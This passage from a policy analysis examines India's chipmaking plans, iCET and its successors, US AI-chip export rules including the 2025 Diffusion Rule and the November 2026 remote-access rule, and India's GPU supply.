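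The cost objection is harder to answer. China has gained share quickly in older chips, as Nandi notes, and many competing fabs paid off their machines long ago. The subsidy covers construction, so it will not help if Dholera has to sell below cost. Tata is trying to line up customers early. It is preparing to make Nexperia's MOSFETs, simple power switches that do not need fine features, and is exploring production for L&T Semiconductor, an Indian design company. Neither arrangement is yet a firm order with a published size.

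The other argument for subsidy is India's engineers, but it mainly supports subsidising design. India has 20 per cent of the world's chip design engineers, according to Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras. Sanjay Nayak, a former head of the equipment maker Tejas Networks, told the magazine that the real value will come from owning the intellectual property and also manufacturing in India. But Indian companies can own the intellectual property without manufacturing in India. Nvidia became rich without a fab, and an Indian start-up can also send its designs to Taiwan. Design skills also do not transfer easily to a factory floor. CG Semi sent its operators to Malaysia for training, according to Prokerala's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026).

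The India Forum's *Geopolitical Limits of India’s Semiconductor Ambitions* (2024) objects instead that American dominance of the supply chain will keep India from becoming a major chipmaking hub. India has since joined Pax Silica, and American dominance matters less for mature-node chips because the machines that make them are widely available. It still matters a great deal for advanced chips, where a few foreign companies decide who gets the technology.

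### Why these plants will not make AI accelerators

An AI accelerator needs many billions of transistors close together, and Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion. Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics chip, from 2015, had 8 billion on about 600 square millimetres. At that density, the A100's transistors would cover roughly 4,000 square millimetres, nearly five times the largest area that a standard chip-printing machine can expose at once. At the density of Nvidia's 90 nm chips from 2006, they would cover more than half of a 300 mm wafer. The older transistors would also use far more electricity for the same work.

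Designers could spread the work over many small chips, but moving data between them takes time and power. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm design. Dholera could one day make a similarly modest accelerator for running small models, but not a competitive one for training large models.

The packaging plants do not fill the gap either. The confirmed ones handle ordinary memory and chips for uses such as cars and scooters. The 3D Glass plant in Odisha comes closest to the packaging that accelerators need, but construction began only in April 2026, and the processors and stacked memory would still have to come from abroad.

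## How do iCET and US export controls affect India's access to AI compute?

Nearly all the AI accelerators India imports come from American companies. The US government can therefore limit India's AI compute by changing its export controls, and it nearly did so in 2025. By December 2026, largely for reasons unrelated to iCET, an Indian company could generally buy advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence, unless it meant to rent a large number of them to Chinese firms.

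### What iCET could and could not deliver

Narendra Modi and Joe Biden launched iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, iCET differed from earlier technology schemes because the two countries' national security councils led it. The councils can push several ministries at once when a project is stuck, but they do not issue export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues those for commercial chips. When a newspaper headline announced that the United States was offering India critical technologies under iCET, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) commented that this would surprise anyone who had worked to negotiate access to them.

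The two national security advisers led review meetings in January 2023 and June 2024. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, concluded that the initiative was delivering results. They are sympathetic observers who describe themselves as participants of a sort. Their best evidence is that India settled a tax agreement with Micron in under six months, when comparable agreements take up to six years. But they accept that Micron's investment was not a direct result of iCET.

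The other examples are modest. Applied Materials opened a centre for testing chipmaking equipment. Lam Research promised to train 60,000 Indian engineers and expected to reach about 2,800 students in 2024. At that pace the programme would take more than twenty years, though the company planned to expand it. These projects help India build a chip industry but do not supply GPUs.

In September 2024 Modi and Biden also announced a national-security fab in India, a partnership between two Indian firms and the US Space Force. It would make infrared chips, as well as gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips suited to radar and power electronics. The chips would serve both countries' militaries and civilian uses such as high-speed trains, but they can't be used to train AI models.

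The civilian customers matter to the fab's finances. Chaudhuri and Bhandari point to an earlier American programme for buying military chips from trusted fabs, in which military orders never exceeded 2 per cent of any fab's sales. The new fab was supposed to have support from the India Semiconductor Mission, but it is not among the twelve projects the government had approved by mid-2026.

Pacific Forum's *India US semiconductor partnership will endure change in US government* (2024) predicted that the progress made under iCET would outlast the Biden administration. In February 2025, Modi and Donald Trump announced a successor to iCET called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), according to Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group*. In their joint statement, they promised a roadmap by the end of that year for building American AI infrastructure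 in India, so TRUST addressed India's access to compute more directly than iCET had.

It is unclear whether TRUST still operates as a separate programme. The 2026 agreements had other names, Pax Silica and the US-India AI Opportunity Partnership. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* connects the partnership with the White House's effort to supply allies with American AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

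In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, in the top tier, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. India was in the middle tier with most of the world. Because Japan and Australia were in the top tier, India was the only Quad member whose chip imports the United States proposed to cap, even after two and a half years of iCET.

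The rule limited imports by total processing performance (TPP) rather than by number of chips. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. A middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allowance would have covered far fewer of them.

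| Limit for a middle-tier country | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, outside the cap | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Approved operator, per company by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | 140,000 |

The Indian government was then planning to obtain 10,000 GPUs for its AI programme, a fifth of the cap. It might not have needed to use its allowance under the cap, because it was relying on private data-centre companies to buy the chips. Fourteen companies have since won bids to take part. If BIS had treated each as a separate buyer, they could have imported 23,800 H100s a year as small orders outside the cap.

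The rule would have hurt large private projects more. Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, and a centre of that size can hold several hundred thousand GPUs. Reliance would have needed American approval as a trusted operator, subject to security conditions. American cloud companies with their own approval could have built in India outside the country cap. The rule would therefore have made it easier for India to rent compute from Microsoft or Amazon than to own it.

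None of this took effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In the intervening eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

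### How many GPUs does India have?

The government's count stood at 38,000 GPUs on 17 February 2026, and Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more within weeks, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). Private companies run these GPUs and offer them to researchers and start-ups through the IndiaAI Mission, a ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) programme that pays part of the rent. The count excludes GPUs that Indian companies and American cloud providers run for their own business. It is unclear whether all of the extra 20,000 have arrived.

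Digital Watch's *India’s AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* (2026) summarises a panel held three days after Vaishnaw's announcement, where Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, said that India's main bottleneck was a lack of GPUs and that only a few thousand were available. Gupta sells GPU capacity and would gain from a bigger programme. His figure and the official count could both be right, because a company can commit chips before it installs them, and installed chips may already have users. The official count also mixes chips of very different computing power, since the winning bidders offered products from Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

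Much less compute has reached users than the headline figure of 38,000 GPUs suggests. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The 38,000 GPUs could supply that much in about ten days. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. ANI's figure may leave out some allocations to the 20 government-backed Indian foundation models. But if most of the 38,000 chips are in India, US export controls cannot explain why approved use is so low. Slow approvals, slow installation or a shortage of teams able to use the chips are more likely causes.

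### What the November 2026 rule requires

A Chinese AI company that cannot import Nvidia's chips can rent them in another country. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. That requirement did not cover renting chips that someone else owned. The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to cover such rentals, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

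Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

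Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, which is a small share of a large data centre. The threshold applies to the total across linked sites, so an operator that runs data centres in Mumbai and Delhi as one system cannot stay below it by splitting a Chinese customer between them. An operator that buys chips for Indian customers and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence then. An operator that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

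For most Indian operators, the rule will mean more paperwork. Few Chinese AI companies are likely to rent in India, where the government has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020. But Business Standard reported in October that the IndiaAI bidders would probably offer capacity to firms worldwide. These bidders will now have to trace the ownership of each large foreign customer. Their suppliers may be stricter than BIS. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia's resellers were warning neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, not to rent to Chinese firms.

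The second part of the rule does not cover India for now. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, unless the buyer has an American parent. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Adding India would harm its chip design as well as its imports. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in listed countries to show foreign fabs that their chips are not controlled AI chips, so an Indian start-up could have trouble getting its own accelerator made in Taiwan.

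### Would Gateway House's proposals help?

Gateway House has published two proposals relevant to compute. Both predate these rules, and neither mentions export controls. The only known Gateway House item on iCET is the 2023 interview with Keshap.

The first is *India's AI Future* (2023), which Brijesh Singh, a senior police officer and adjunct fellow at Gateway House, wrote for the Indian Express. Singh warned that India had no major investment in AI chip design and that cloud computing for training large models was scarce and expensive. He called for a national AI strategy, more research funding, new research institutes, incentives for corporate research and protection for displaced workers. His diagnosis was sound, but none of his recommendations would have directly provided GPUs. Seven months later, the government approved the IndiaAI Mission and made computing capacity a central part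 of it.

The second proposal deals with hardware more directly. Gateway House's *A public G20 inclusive AI platform* (2024), by Kripalani and seven co-authors from India, South Africa, Russia and China, proposes an "AI Stack" modelled on India Stack, a set of public digital systems that includes the Aadhaar identity scheme. Volunteer and professional developers would write open-source AI tools to help small businesses with tasks such as marketing and forecasting demand. The G20 countries would pool data and work with private partners to build computing centres in developing countries. India, Brazil and South Africa could run the first pilot.

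Open software helps a country that is short of hardware because it saves the largest expense, which is training a model. An Indian company can adapt a published model with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. A model with 70 billion parameters usually takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs two H100s. It can be compressed to a quarter of that size and fit on one, with some loss of quality. The compressed model is probably good enough for a tool that drafts invoices in Marathi.

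Free software helps less as the number of users grows, since each answer still takes processing time. Tens of millions of shopkeepers using the AI Stack every day would need a great many GPUs. Kripalani and her co-authors ask for computing centres for this reason, but they do not estimate how many chips the centres would need, what they would cost or who would supply them.

The choice of partners has since become a problem too. Brazil, one of the three pilot countries, now needs US licences for advanced chips. China and Russia, both G20 members, are under US arms embargoes, so a shared centre in India that served their companies could pass the 12-million threshold. The AI Stack would be easier to build among the Quad countries than across the G20, but it would then lose much of its purpose as a public good for the developing world.

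### Does alignment secure supply?

American officials are keen to sell AI technology. At India's AI summit in February 2026, they presented American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). India and the United States said the same month, in their framework for an interim trade deal, that they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. The framework sets no quantity and does not guarantee India an exemption from future licence rules.

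Singapore's treatment suggests that alignment with the US is not enough to keep a country off the November list. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, as India does, and was still listed, as was Thailand, a US treaty ally. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that the Southeast Asian countries on the list had served as transshipment networks. They were listed because of the risk that chips would leak to China.

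Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped more than a thousand servers with advanced AI chips to Russia. Stopping such shipments would probably protect India's own supply of these chips better than another joint initiative.

An opinion article in The Sunday Guardian, an Indian weekly, disagrees and calls dependence on another country for AI infrastructure a profound strategic vulnerability. Events since January 2025 support part of this view. In under two years, BIS proposed to cap India's imports, dropped the cap and then gave itself a quick way to impose licences on any country, all without India having a vote.

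But the article's remedy, AI that India develops and controls itself, still needs chips. Buying from several American companies does not help, because Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google are all subject to the same US rules. Huawei is the main alternative, but BIS warned in 2025 that using its Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls. Switching to Huawei would also do little for India's autonomy, because it would replace American suppliers with a Chinese one.

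For the next several years, India can reduce the harm from a change in US policy, but it cannot avoid depending on the US. Owning more of its GPUs would help, because a new licence rule stops future shipments but leaves installed chips running, whereas a foreign cloud provider can end a rental contract at short notice. A written commitment from Washington on licences for several years of purchases would also help, but neither iCET nor the February framework contains one.
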